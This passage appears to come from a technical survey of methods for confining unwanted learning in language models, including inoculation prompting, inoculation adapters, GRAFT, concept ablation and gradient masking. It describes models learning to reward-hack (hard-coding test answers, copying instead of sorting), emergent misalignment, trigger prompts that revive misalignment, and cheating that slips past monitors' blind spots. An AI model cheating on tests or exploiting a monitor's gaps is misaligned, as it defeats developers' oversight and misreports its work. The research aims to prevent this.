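The method also reduced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault makes a model behave badly in many other situations. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start to express hostility to humanity. When every training prompt included "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the model still learned to write insecure code but was misaligned far less often in other situations. The same sentence also worked for two other narrow datasets.

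At about the same time, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) published the method under the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a small Qwen model on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the answer the visible test expected. During training, they told the model to write code that would pass only that test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model later solved more problems correctly than before training. It had apparently learned from the cheating solutions to follow instructions and write valid Python.

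The wording of the instruction affects how well it works. Across four experiments, instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally protected better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But when the aim was to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers, an instruction was much less effective if it told the model to "respond", rather than "behave", as if the user's solution were right.

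#### Compared with GRAFT

For the number puzzles, Ward and colleagues tried several such instructions and reported the best one. It reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, and the model solved fewer puzzles honestly than with GRAFT. Some cheating also spread to HumanEval (6.0% of attempts) and LeetCode (24.8%). They tuned the learning rate separately for GRAFT but not for this method, so the comparison may slightly favour GRAFT.

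When only half the puzzles allowed cheating, inoculation prompting matched GRAFT in both honest solving and cheating, and every other method solved about as many puzzles honestly. The other half came with a statement that the test was read-only and gave no reward for changing it, so a model could keep learning to solve those puzzles honestly even if it cheated on all the rest. GRAFT's clear lead over inoculation prompting on the puzzles therefore comes from a setting where every puzzle allows cheating, which may be unusual in practice.

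#### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Inoculation prompting has no region to remove, so whatever the model learns about the bad behaviour stays in its weights. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, became misaligned again under several other instructions, including harmless ones. Tan and colleagues had already found that the instruction "You write insecure code" could bring out wider misalignment in their inoculated models, even though that instruction mentions only insecure code.

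*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a related method in which the training instructions contain an invented word for a kind of quarantine. Every cue that resembled those instructions increased misalignment. Instructions that denied the quarantine often did too, though the size of the increase varied widely between training runs. The behaviour apparently depended more on the instruction's wording than on its meaning.

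In these models, the behaviour generalised less to ordinary prompts but more to prompts that resembled the training instruction. A low rate of bad behaviour under ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour has been confined, because a developer who didn't also test prompts resembling the training instruction would miss the increase.

### Inoculation adapters

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the instruction with a removable adapter. They train a LoRA adapter on the unwanted behaviour alone, freeze it, and switch it on while training a second adapter on data that show both wanted and unwanted behaviour. They then discard the first adapter and keep the second. Unlike the security vector method, this keeps the original model frozen throughout.

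In one of their nine tests, Riché and colleagues trained a model on French answers that recommended dangerous extreme sports. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. They prepared the inoculation adapter with 5,000 ordinary chat questions and answers that another model had rewritten to be badly misaligned. None of these examples were related to sports. In six of the tests, they also made adapters from examples that closely matched the later training data, but these worked no better on average, so a developer could reuse one adapter for many tasks.

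#### Does the adapter have to carry the behaviour?

Any frozen adapter changes the conditions of training, so Riché and colleagues tested whether the benefit depends on what the adapter contains. An adapter of the same size with random weights gave no protection. An adapter trained on an unrelated behaviour gave some protection, but much less than the right one, and it also reduced the wanted behaviour. In most tests, the loss was also lower at the start of training with the right adapter attached, which fits the idea that it leaves the new adapter less to learn.

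An adapter can also work when instructing the model to show the unwanted behaviour does not. In one test, a model was trained to answer in French written in a cipher that it could not use on request. The aim was for it to learn French without the cipher, although it never saw a plain French word in training. Inoculation adapters achieved this, but with inoculation prompting the model still learned the cipher. The adapters also did well when safety training made the model refuse to produce hate speech on instruction, and when a base model did not reliably follow instructions.

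For the base model, Riché and colleagues also trained a temporary adapter to follow instructions and kept it switched on while they trained the inoculation adapter, so that the inoculation adapter learned only to flatter the user. Otherwise, it would have learned to follow instructions too. An inoculation adapter trained on examples that also teach something useful may keep the new adapter from learning the useful part.

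#### Gates on the inoculation adapter

The plain method suppressed unwanted behaviour strongly but also reduced wanted behaviour. Two variants add gates that depend on the input, similar to those in DISeL. In the first, the inoculation adapter's output changes from BAx to

B(g(x) ⊙ Ax), where g(x) = σ(Wx + b)

Each entry of g(x) is a gate between 0 and 1 that scales one of the inoculation adapter's rank-one parts. The gates all start at 0.5 and learn 30 times as fast as the new adapter. Training can therefore strengthen the inoculation adapter on inputs where it helps to predict the data and weaken it elsewhere.

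The second variant also multiplies the corresponding parts of the new adapter by 1 − g(x), so the new adapter is weak and learns little where the inoculation adapter is strong. This is a soft version of masks that divide each example between two regions, except that the division is learned during training without labels.

| Variant | Wanted behaviour kept | Unwanted behaviour suppressed | Harmless prompts that bring it back |
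|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | Least | Most | None found |
| Gates on the inoculation adapter | More | Less | A few, with weak effects |
| Gates on both adapters | Most | Least | Several, with visible effects |

The last column comes from three tests in which Riché and colleagues searched for prompts of the kind that had defeated inoculation prompting, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant". Even with gates on both adapters, such prompts had much weaker effects than after inoculation prompting. In two of the tests, an automated auditor found no new triggers for the plain variant or the one with gates on the inoculation adapter. Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence, since other triggers could exist.

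Averaged over the nine tests, the three variants gave better combinations of wanted and unwanted behaviour than the methods they were compared with, but results varied too much between tests to be certain how large the advantage is. Riché and colleagues chose the best of several prompts for inoculation prompting in four of the tests, but used the first inoculation adapter they trained in each, so the comparison did not favour their own method. They could not predict which variant would suit a new task.

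### GRAFT and a frozen adapter compared

Ward and colleagues compared GRAFT with an inoculation adapter on Qwen3-32B. They fine-tuned the model, without reinforcement learning, on recordings of stronger models working through multi-step programming tasks. Half of the recordings showed cheating, and the researchers labelled a random fifth of those. The labelled recordings, a tenth of all the data, trained only GRAFT's forget adapter. About 44% of the unlabelled recordings also showed cheating. A random 1% of the unlabelled recordings trained only the retain adapter, and the rest trained both adapters.

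For the comparison, the researchers trained a forget adapter on the labelled recordings, froze it and then trained the retain adapter on the rest. They tested each model on 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt to look for ways to pass without doing the work.

| Model | Cheating when told to cheat |
|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-32B | about 30% |
| Trained on honest recordings only | about 30% |
| Two adapters without routing | about 80% |
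| GRAFT | 0% |

Under this prompt, GRAFT also solved as many tasks correctly as the model trained on honest recordings, which would take a perfect monitor to collect. The researchers read the GRAFT model's attempts and found that it always tried to solve the task honestly. They report that GRAFT also did better than the inoculation adapter. This suggests that letting the forget adapter keep learning alongside the retain adapter has some benefit, and it is relevant to the three explanations they propose for why GRAFT works.

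The evidence is thin because each method had only one training run and each model made one attempt per task under this prompt. A model that never cheated in 99 attempts could still have a true cheating rate of up to about 3%. The labelled recordings also contained a lot of ordinary programming, which the frozen adapter would have learned along with the cheating. Riché and colleagues try to avoid this by training on the unwanted behaviour alone, so the test may understate how well an inoculation adapter can work.

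Without the prompt to cheat, GRAFT had one of the lowest rates of cheating, but nearly every method was below about 5%. Two adapters without routing were also below that level, and they solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT. Routing therefore showed a clear advantage only when the model was told to cheat. Developers might want a model to follow that instruction, for instance to look for weaknesses in their own tests. Ward and colleagues acknowledge this and present the result only as evidence that GRAFT can reduce a tendency.

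### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Inoculation adds the unwanted behaviour during training. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) removes the ideas behind it. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* describes a mask on directions in the model's activations, each of which may run across many neurons. If v is a direction of length 1 and h is the activation vector, the mask computes

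h − (h · v)v

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (1, 2). Then h · v is 2.2, and the mask subtracts 2.2 times v from h, which leaves (−0.32, 0.24). The result has no component along v, although neither neuron is zero. Zeroing one neuron instead would have removed only part of the concept, along with other information. The backward pass applies the same calculation, so the gradient has no component along v either. After training, the developer removes the mask and uses the model normally.

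One way to find the directions is to fine-tune a copy of the model without the mask, compare its activations with the original model's, and look for the main directions in which they differ. A person then reads the texts that activate each direction most strongly and decides whether the direction represents something unwanted. In models trained to write insecure code, text about crime, violence or secrets activated some of the directions.

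With these directions masked, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model still learned to write insecure code, but its misalignment on other questions was 18 times lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. In a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, misalignment was 6 times lower. Training on fewer examples of insecure code did not achieve the same result, so the mask did more than slow learning in general. Masking directions chosen at random also worked less well.

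CAFT also helped with misleading shortcuts. In one task, a model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun, but in every training example the correct pronoun also matched a stereotype about the person's profession. When the researchers reversed this link in the test, a model fine-tuned without CAFT usually chose the wrong pronoun. In some such tasks, CAFT raised accuracy from almost 0% to almost 100%. It failed when the model had to distinguish two closely related points of grammar, because the researchers could not find separate directions for them.

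CAFT does not reserve a region of the network for unwanted behaviour, so there is nothing to delete after fine-tuning. It relies on the model learning something else when the chosen directions are masked. The model may instead use other directions that represent the same concept, or learn a different unwanted behaviour that the mask does not cover.

#### The forward and backward parts of the mask

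CAFT masks both the activations and the gradient. Its developers later tested each part separately on the Qwen and Mistral models. In one model, masking only the activations worked almost as well as the full method, but masking only the gradient did not. In the other, masking only the activations had no effect, while masking only the gradient kept most of the benefit.

A likely reason is that removing a direction also changes the model's behaviour during training. In some models, setting the component along v to zero may push the activations towards misalignment, so that the mask supplies the bad behaviour, as inoculation does. A related method, preventative steering, does this deliberately by adding the unwanted direction during training and removing it afterwards. In experiments with CAFT, the mask was replaced with a constant push along the same directions. The push that worked in one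 model was the opposite of the one that worked in the other, which fits this explanation. The experiments did not fully explain why masking the gradient was enough in only one of the models.

Riché and colleagues included preventative steering and CAFT in their nine tests. On average, preventative steering gave one of the better combinations of wanted and unwanted behaviour, though inoculation adapters did better and CAFT did worse. The researchers took CAFT's directions from the inoculation adapter and used another model instead of a human to interpret them, so choosing the directions more carefully might have improved CAFT's results.

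## What happens to examples that carry no label

Labelling always misses some examples, such as biology articles that a classifier overlooks or kinds of cheating that a monitor doesn't catch. In Expand, Route, Ablate and in SGTM, an unlabelled example updates the whole network. In GRAFT, where the original model is frozen, it updates both adapters. In all three methods, then, no mask stops unlabelled examples from updating the parameters that remain after ablation. Masking still removed more than filtering did in several experiments with missing labels. It would have had no advantage if those parameters had learned from unlabelled examples as they do in ordinary training, because ablation would then have removed only what was learned from the labelled ones.

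### The absorption hypothesis

Cloud and colleagues explain this by a process they call absorption, which has three steps.

1. Labelled examples build features in the reserved region that are useful for more than those examples.
2. The reserved region also runs on related examples without labels, and its features improve the predictions there.
3. Little error remains on those examples, so the rest of the network gets only a weak push to learn the same features.

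In the story model, for instance, the added neurons may learn from labelled stories to predict "tree" after "climbed the". When an unlabelled story contains the same phrase, the added neurons run and the model already predicts "tree". The unlabelled story may also strengthen the features in the added neurons, which would increase absorption as training continues.

The second step fails if the reserved region does not run on unlabelled examples. This happens in DEMix, where the forget expert stays off for unlabelled stories, so the retain expert learns about trees without it.

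Cloud and colleagues found that DEMix did fail in this way. Whenever some labels were missing, deleting the forget expert lowered the loss on forget stories, so the model became better at the stories it was supposed to forget. Apart from absorption, the difference in training data might alone have made the retain expert better at tree stories. The forget expert had learned all its English from the labelled tree stories, while the retain expert had learned from a much larger set that included the unlabelled ones.

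In a second comparison, Roland and colleagues tested GRAM, the method with one removable module per subject, after removing the labels from half of the training data of their 800-million-parameter model. On unlabelled text, GRAM ran and updated the core and all the modules, while the LoRA method trained its core on that text before adding any adapters. With the modules off, GRAM performed about as well on the restricted subjects as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training. The figure was 85% for both the LoRA method and filtering.

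The LoRA adapters therefore gave no protection against missing labels, as the hypothesis predicts, because they were absent when the core learned. But the core in GRAM had learned from unlabelled virology papers while the virology module was running, and may have come to depend on that module. Switching it off would then worsen the model's predictions even if the core had learned some virology. Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's advantage to absorption but acknowledge that they have not tested this directly.

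### An illustration with two paths

A small invented network shows how absorption could work. It has two parallel paths, each of which multiplies the input by two weights in turn:

y = r₂r₁x + s₂s₁x

Suppose labelled examples have raised both weights of the reserved path, r₁ and r₂, to 1.0, while both shared weights, s₁ and s₂, are 0.1. For an input of 1, the output is 1.01. Both paths then learn from an unlabelled example whose correct output is slightly higher. The table gives the sizes of the changes relative to the error and the learning rate.

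| | Reserved path | Shared path |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Change in each weight | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Resulting change in the output | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| Share of the total change | 99% | 1% |

The gradient for a weight is proportional to the other weight in its path, so the reserved weights change ten times as much. The network then multiplies each change by that other weight again, so the effect on the output is a hundred times as large. If training continues in small steps, all four weights grow by the same factor and the shares stay the same.

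If the correct output is exactly 1.01, the labelled examples have already removed the error. Every gradient is then zero, and neither path changes.

With the reserved path switched off, as in DEMix, the output is only 0.01. The shared path then grows until it produces 1.01 by itself, so deleting the reserved path afterwards removes none of that output.

The figure of 99% depends on favourable assumptions. If all four weights are still 0.1 when the unlabelled example arrives, each path takes half of the change, so unlabelled examples that arrive before the reserved region has specialised can leak freely into the shared units. Real networks also have many more shared units than reserved ones. In the model trained on English and Spanish stories, the ratio in each MLP layer was 31 to 1. With 31 shared paths like the one above, the reserved path's share falls to 76%.

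### Measuring leakage

Shilov and colleagues measured how much the shared parameters learn from unlabelled examples. They used the bilingual story models, with Spanish as the forget data, and worked in four steps.

1. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish. This gave a curve linking the number of Spanish tokens in training to the loss on new Spanish stories.
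2. They trained a model with SGTM, leaving some of the Spanish unlabelled, then ablated the reserved region and measured the Spanish loss.
3. They found how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss, by interpolating between the two nearest points on the curve.
4. They divided this number by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens. The result is the leakage.

When a fifth of the Spanish was unlabelled, the SGTM model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After ablation, its loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore about 0.0067, or one token in 150. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns from the missed tokens exactly as an ordinary model would. In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish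 was unlabelled.

These percentages are shares of tokens, and what a model learns is not proportional to the number of tokens. It learns far more from the first million tokens of a language than from the hundredth million, so a leakage of 0.7% can leave much more than 0.7% of its knowledge of Spanish in place.

The measurement also has errors in both directions. Shilov and colleagues left out their usual adjustment of the output probabilities to make models of different sizes easier to compare, so the true leakage may be higher. But labelled Spanish stories could update the shared token embeddings in this experiment. Whatever the embeddings learned from those stories counts towards the leakage, even though it did not come from unlabelled text.

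Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The reserved region stayed at one attention head and 64 neurons per layer, which was an eighth of the neurons in the smallest model and a thirty-second in the largest. Shilov and colleagues contrast the fall in leakage with earlier research on poisoned data, in which roughly the same number of malicious documents could influence models of any size. If documents that a filter misses have a similar effect, larger models need more accurate filters, whereas masking may become more tolerant of errors.

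However, the largest model also trained for about eight times as many steps as the smallest, so its reserved region had longer to specialise. The experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of longer training. Even the largest model was tiny by current standards.

### What the gradients show

Low leakage does not reveal how the Spanish stayed out of the shared parameters. To investigate, Shilov and colleagues took a model trained with complete labels and ran new stories through it without any masks. For each story, they computed the relative gradient norm, which is the size of the gradient for a set of parameters divided by the size of those parameters:

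|∇θ| / |θ|

Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the reserved region than in the shared parameters, and English stories did the opposite. The reserved region also received much larger gradients from Spanish than from English. No mask was active, so these results support the idea that an unlabelled Spanish story mainly updates the region trained on labelled Spanish.

The shared parameters are harder to explain. Their gradients were only slightly larger for English than for Spanish, yet the leakage measurements imply that these parameters learned very little Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

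This measure can also miss strong absorption, as the two-path illustration shows. The reserved path's gradients are ten times as large as the shared path's, but so are its weights. Both paths therefore have the same relative gradient norm, even though 99% of the change in output goes through the reserved path. When the norms do differ, they are still only indirect evidence of absorption. The test also covers only a finished model with complete labels, so it does not show what unlabelled Spanish does early in training, before the reserved region has specialised.

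### Three explanations for GRAFT

Ward and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GRAFT, but in exploratory experiments on their toy tasks, the gradient norms did not differ strongly between the two adapters. This does not rule out absorption, for the reason just given, but it means GRAFT lacks the main direct evidence for absorption in SGTM. Ward and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why the retain adapter learns so little from cheating that the monitor misses.

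With less exploration, the model would rarely try the forms of cheating that the monitor misses. Under GRAFT, a model that fakes the test still earns full reward, so switching to a less obvious cheat would not increase its reward.

Both adapters run when the program computes the update for an unflagged cheat. If the forget adapter has learned from flagged cheating to make unflagged cheating likely too, the model has little left to learn from that example, so the update would be smaller. Inoculation relies on the same principle.

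In Ward and colleagues' sense, absorption would mean that the forget adapter takes a larger share of whatever update remains, because it already has features related to cheating. Cloud and colleagues' hypothesis is broader, since its third step relies on the error being small, which shrinks the update. In the illustration, the 99% share is absorption in the narrow sense, while the case with no error left is an extreme form of smaller updates.

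The table compares the explanations with GRAFT's results.

| Explanation | Number puzzles | Toy tasks where unflagged forms kept appearing | Fine-tuning on fixed recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less exploration | Fits well | Cannot explain it | Cannot apply |
| Smaller updates | Possible | Possible | Possible, but probably incomplete |
| Absorption (larger share to the forget adapter) | Possible | Possible | Possible |

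In the number puzzles, the forms of cheating that the monitor missed never became common, even with both adapters on. The retain adapter therefore had few examples of them to learn from, and reduced exploration may be enough to explain the result. That explanation does not work for the toy tasks in which the model kept producing unflagged forms throughout training. It also does not apply to the recordings of programming tasks or to pretraining text such as the Spanish stories, because the model could not influence what they contained.

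Smaller updates could help in all these cases. But if that were the whole explanation, a forget adapter trained in advance and then frozen should work as well as one that keeps learning. On the recordings, GRAFT did better than such a frozen adapter. This suggests that absorption plays some role, although the comparison used only one training run per method.

Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak. The leakage measurements on Spanish also cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because smaller updates and a larger share for the reserved region would both keep Spanish out of the shared parameters. The difference matters to developers because a frozen adapter is simpler to train and would be enough if smaller updates accounted for the whole effect.

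### Replacing labels with a steering vector

If the reserved region can absorb so much unlabelled data, a developer may need very few labels. An independent 2026 experiment, which Ward and colleagues cite, tested this with a steering vector. The vector was the average difference between a 4-billion-parameter model's activations on cheating and honest solutions, taken over about 20 pairs. New attempts whose activations or gradients pointed in that direction would count as cheating and train only a removable adapter.

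Without routing, the model cheated in 32% of test attempts, and with routing it never did. But a vector that contrasted vampires with werewolves worked just as well. To save time, the experimenter had added ready-made cheating solutions to the early training batches, while the model had written all the other attempts. The vector only had to distinguish these two sources, which almost any meaningful direction could do.

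When the model wrote every attempt itself, no such vector distinguished cheating from honest work well enough to replace labels. The best vector scored 0.45 out of 1 on a measure that gives extra weight to avoiding false alarms.

The experimenter then used the pairs only to set the starting weights of two adapters, hoping that cheating would collect in the adapter that started out pointing towards it. Removing that adapter reduced cheating from 53% to about 20%. But a control with the directions reversed ended at 22%, so the choice of direction made little difference. The runs were short and the tests used only 32 prompts, so these results don't rule out that a better version could work.

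### Random errors and blind spots

In most tests with missing labels, researchers chose at random which examples to leave unlabelled. Cloud and colleagues did so with the tree stories, Shilov and colleagues with the Spanish stories, and Ward and colleagues with the recordings. Random selection is the easiest case for absorption because the unlabelled examples closely resemble the labelled ones, so the reserved region already has the features it needs to predict them.

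A real classifier or monitor tends to miss examples because they differ from those it catches. For example, a filter that searches for virus names misses a text that describes the same procedure as a caught text but doesn't name the virus. If the reserved region has no features suited to such a text, it has no advantage in learning from it over the shared parameters, which are far more numerous.

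The effect of a penalty also depends on the type of error. Suppose that a monitor catches a random half of all cheating and the model loses 2 points each time it is caught. The model then loses 1 point per cheat on average, and it can't predict which attempts the monitor will miss. If the monitor instead never catches one particular form of cheating, that form carries no penalty, and training can lead the model to it. A penalty that works well when errors are random may therefore fail when the monitor always misses the same form, even if it misses a similar share of cheating overall.

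Ward and colleagues built such blind spots into their reinforcement learning experiments, and GRAFT usually worked despite them. When they swapped the forms that the monitor caught with those it missed, GRAFT failed in the addition task but not in the city and persona tasks. They attribute its success in those two tasks to the monitor still catching a substantial share of the unwanted answers. GRAFT fails if what the forget adapter learns from the flagged forms does not carry over to the others. The monitors were also simple rules with blind spots the researchers chose, whereas a language model used as a monitor might make less regular mistakes.

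Wikipedia's topic classifier made natural errors, yet SGTM still removed more biology than filtering did when both had the same loss on other subjects. This suggests that masking can tolerate labelling errors that aren't random. But calculating the leakage would require knowing which unlabelled passages contain biology.

Wrongly labelling an example as safe can do more harm than leaving it unlabelled. SGTM switches off the reserved region for labelled retain data, so only the shared parameters can learn any biology in those articles, as in DEMix. In the Spanish experiments, the labelled retain data contained only English stories, even when Shilov and colleagues simulated a poor classifier that mislabelled some English as Spanish. The tests therefore cover unlabelled Spanish stories and English stories mislabelled as Spanish, but not Spanish stories mislabelled as English.

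GRAFT has the same weakness when it trains the retain adapter alone. In the experiment with recordings, the random sample used to train that adapter probably included many that showed cheating, yet the model still learned to avoid cheating. Ward and colleagues consider a small amount of such contamination tolerable when the training data are fixed. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, so if the retain adapter is rewarded for cheating, it may cheat more often and then be trained on even more cheating.

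## What confinement costs in useful learning

Masks can harm a model even when every label is correct. Before developing Memorization Sinks, Ghosal and colleagues saw this when they tried a more direct way to keep memorised text separate from general ability.

### Strict gradient masking on repeated text

They used the same 20,100 children's stories as in their other small experiments, with 100 of them repeated 128 times. They divided the neurons in each MLP layer into a memorisation group and a generalisation group. Every neuron ran on every story, but repeated stories could update only the memorisation group, and all other stories could update only the generalisation group.

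This model did much worse than an ordinary one on new stories, even with all its neurons switched on, probably because no MLP neuron could learn from all the data. Repeated stories made up 12,800 of the 32,800 story readings in training, so the generalisation neurons missed about 39% of the readings and the memorisation neurons missed the other 61%. Removing the memorisation neurons made the model even worse, and did more harm as training went on.

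These masks were stricter than those in most other experiments. In Expand, Route, Ablate, for example, ordinary stories update the whole network, and the ablation is followed by brief fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the lowest loss before removal, so other settings might have reduced the damage from removal. The experiment shows that complete separation is harmful, but it does not measure how much harm milder masks would do.

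### How shared parameters come to depend on the reserved region

Removing the memorisation neurons becomes increasingly harmful, even though the generalisation neurons never learned from the repeated stories. This may be because the generalisation neurons trained while the memorisation neurons were contributing to the output.

In the simplest case, the output is g + m, where g is the shared part and m is the reserved part, and the correct output on ordinary text is 1. Suppose m has reached 0.4 by learning from forget data, and a mask stops ordinary text from changing it. Training on ordinary text then raises g only until the sum is correct, so g settles at 0.6. When the developer removes m, the output drops to 0.6. If the developer instead switches m off while g trains, g reaches 1 and removing m leaves the output correct.

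The table shows how the problem develops if g starts at 0 and each step corrects 1% of the remaining error.

| Training steps | g, trained with m on | g, trained with m off | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 300 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

#### The co-adaptation theorem

Ghosal and colleagues prove a more general version for a two-layer linear network. The first layer is fixed, the second starts at zero, and training minimises the squared error. Training starts with one step on the example to be memorised, which updates only the reserved neurons, and then takes N steps on other examples, which update only the shared neurons. A comparison network is trained on the same examples in the same order, except for the memorised one.

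After the reserved neurons are removed, the two networks' outputs for an input x differ by at least

N × γ × (1 − γ)ᴺ × c² × |x|

Here γ is the learning rate and c is the smallest overlap (dot product) between any two training inputs. The theorem assumes that c is positive, so every input resembles every other to some extent. This matters because the reserved neurons can disturb training on other examples only if they respond to those examples.

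In the informal statement of the theorem, the difference grows in proportion to N, but the full formula guarantees less. With γ = 0.01, the guaranteed minimum rises for about 100 steps and then shrinks almost to zero by step 1,000. In the two-number example, the actual shortfall keeps rising until it levels off at 0.4. The theorem therefore proves that dependence can arise, but not that it keeps growing. It also shows only that the two networks differ, not that the ablated one is worse, so the evidence for growing harm comes from the experiment.

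### Training the shared part to work alone

Three remedies follow from the example, and all of them switch m off for at least part of the training.

Memorization Sinks turn on each reserved neuron only rarely. If m stays at 0.4 and is on for a fraction p of the steps, the best compromise for g is 1 − 0.4p. With p = 0.3, as in the main small experiment, g reaches 0.88 instead of 0.6. The remaining shortfalls would add up if many sinks pushed the output in the same direction. In practice the model seems to have depended little on its sinks, since with them off it predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model.

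SGTM runs its labelled retain data with the reserved region switched off. In the Wikipedia experiment, this data was only a tenth of the non-biology text, but a small share can be enough, given time, because the other 90% updates the reserved region too, so m can change. The steps with m on require g + m = 1, and the steps with m off require g = 1, so both hold only if g is 1 and m is 0. If m were instead fixed at 0.4 and on for 90% of the steps, g would reach only 0.64. The region can still respond strongly to biology, because m stands only for its output on ordinary text.

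Roland and colleagues tested the effect directly in GRAM, where a randomly chosen module sometimes runs on general text. They varied how often a module ran this way in their story model and measured the model's compute ratio on general topics. A ratio of 1 would mean that it matched an ordinary model.

- If no module ever ran on general text, the ratio was 0.98 with all modules off and 0.87 with one on.
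- If one ran on 40% to 80% of the general batches, the ratio was about 0.93 in both cases.
- If one always ran, the ratio with all modules off fell to 0.79.

The last result is strong evidence of co-adaptation, since general performance collapsed only when the core had never been trained without the modules. The middle result shows that a network trained to work both with and without its modules does slightly worse than one trained only without them. Running the modules more often on general text also made them less specialised, and the ratio on restricted topics with their modules on fell from 1.05 to 0.92 over the whole range.

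### GRAFT without its anchor updates

GRAFT's version of this remedy is the anchor update, in which the model practises with the retain adapter alone. In training on the number puzzles, the model made 64 anchor attempts for every 1,024 ordinary ones. Ward and colleagues also trained the model without anchor updates.

| Model | Puzzles solved honestly | Attempts that cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.2% | 4.7% |
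| GRAFT | 79.2% | 1.6% |
| GRAFT without anchor updates | 77.8% | 0.4% |

The anchor updates made no significant difference here, but they were essential in the toy tasks. Without them, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the six toy tasks and below the original model's level in another. Less training cannot explain why a model ends up worse than it started, so the retain adapter had presumably learned changes that worked only in combination with the forget adapter.

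Ward and colleagues suspect that anchor updates would become critical for the puzzles too if training lasted longer. Training took 200 steps on the puzzles and between 500 and 2,000 on the toy tasks, and in the two-number example the shortfall grows with the number of steps. It may also matter that the puzzle model was about 60 times as large and could already solve most of the puzzles, so its adapters had less to add.

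Anchor exercises can be hard to find because they need to resemble the real task without rewarding cheating. Ward and colleagues could not design suitable separate exercises for the toy tasks, so they used the same tasks with a penalty for flagged answers. As a result, the anchor updates also taught the retain adapter the task itself. In another version, the anchors were the prompts on which cheating earned nothing. The model then did not cheat after removal, even with 16 ordinary attempts for every anchor attempt. But training on the anchors alone often improved task performance about as much, so the ordinary attempts may have contributed little useful learning. For realistic settings, the researchers suggest easier exercises that people can check for ways to cheat.

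### Useful skills in the region to be removed

Co-adaptation leaves the shared parameters dependent on the reserved region's output. The region may also learn the wanted skill itself. If g and m both start at zero and learn equally fast from the same examples, each ends at 0.5, and removing m takes away half the skill.

This can happen in GRAFT because honest solutions update both adapters. It is a likely reason why the puzzle-trained model solved fewer problems after removal in the four prompt formats where the cheating had not spread. In the two formats where it had spread, scores rose after removal, from 67.0% to 68.9% on HumanEval and from 27.2% to 31.3% on LeetCode, probably because the model replaced some of its cheating with honest attempts. Such a gain can hide a loss of skill, so the formats without cheating give a better measure of the skill lost through removal.

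Raising GRAM's auxiliary spread, which lets the shared parameters keep more of the useful learning, improved performance on general topics but weakened removal. When Roland and colleagues briefly retrained the model on the removed topics, the compute ratio on those topics reached 0.78 with the lowest setting and 0.97 with the highest, so the removed abilities came back almost completely with the highest setting.

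Models also need enough sinks to recall confined knowledge. In their later work on NULLs, Ghosal and colleagues varied the number of sinks per article in models trained on a quarter of Wikipedia. For facts found in only one article, models with 50 sinks per article gave the correct answer barely more probability than plausible wrong ones. With 250 sinks, they gave it about 5.8 times as much on average. The number of sinks per article had no consistent effect on how well removal worked. Shrinking the total pool of sinks, so that articles shared more of them, reduced recall and slightly increased leakage into the shared neurons.

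With enough sinks, confinement need not reduce how much a model learns. NULLs recalled facts from single articles about as well as an ordinary model with the same number of parameters. The masks in NULLs let the shared neurons learn from every article, unlike the strict masks used on repeated stories.

### When the model only ever cheats

A mask determines where a network stores what it learns from its attempts, but it does not improve those attempts. One of GRAFT's failures, on a sorting task, shows why this matters. A small model received four to eleven numbers and was supposed to return them in order. On half of the prompts, it could instead earn extra reward by copying the list unsorted. Copying could earn about as much as sorting the list perfectly, and it was much easier.

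In the usual version, the prompts where copying earned no extra reward included an explicit instruction to reply with only the sorted list. The model could learn to tell these prompts apart and practise sorting on them. Ward and colleagues then removed the instruction, so the only remaining sign was that the list began with its largest number. The model did not learn to recognise this sign. It copied the list on every prompt and never learned to sort.

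GRAFT could not correct this, because it leaves the reward unchanged and had no successful attempts at sorting to learn from. An ordinary penalty did slightly better because it lowered the reward for the copies that the monitor caught, which made sorting worthwhile on more prompts. If a monitor caught enough of the copying, the developer could solve the problem by no longer rewarding copying.

GRAFT therefore gives up one benefit of a penalty to avoid teaching the model what the monitor misses. A developer can combine the two approaches. Ward and colleagues suggest that a developer with several monitors could use some to set penalties and others only to determine which adapter learns. Another compromise is to penalise the retain adapter's solo attempts, as in the toy tasks.

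### The entanglement argument

The losses in useful learning described so far depend on how the developer trains the model. Another objection is that some losses are unavoidable because wanted and unwanted abilities require the same knowledge. Cloud and colleagues call such abilities entangled and give the example of biology, which includes much of what someone would need to know to build a biological weapon.

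Suppose making a vaccine requires skills A and B, while making a dangerous virus requires A and C. If the developer removes only C, the model can still help with vaccines. But if the model can work out C from A, or if C adds little to A, then removing C achieves little. The developer would have to remove A as well, which would prevent the model from helping with vaccines. No mask can change this, because both tasks require A. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible with any method when abilities overlap substantially.

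Cloud and colleagues reply that gradient routing could be useful even if it doesn't avoid the conflict, because the developer could give up less useful ability for the same reduction in harmful ability. Filtering is a blunt way to remove A's harmful uses, since a filter broad enough to stop a model from learning about weapons through general biology might make the model useless for biology. A mask could in principle confine a narrower set of skills.

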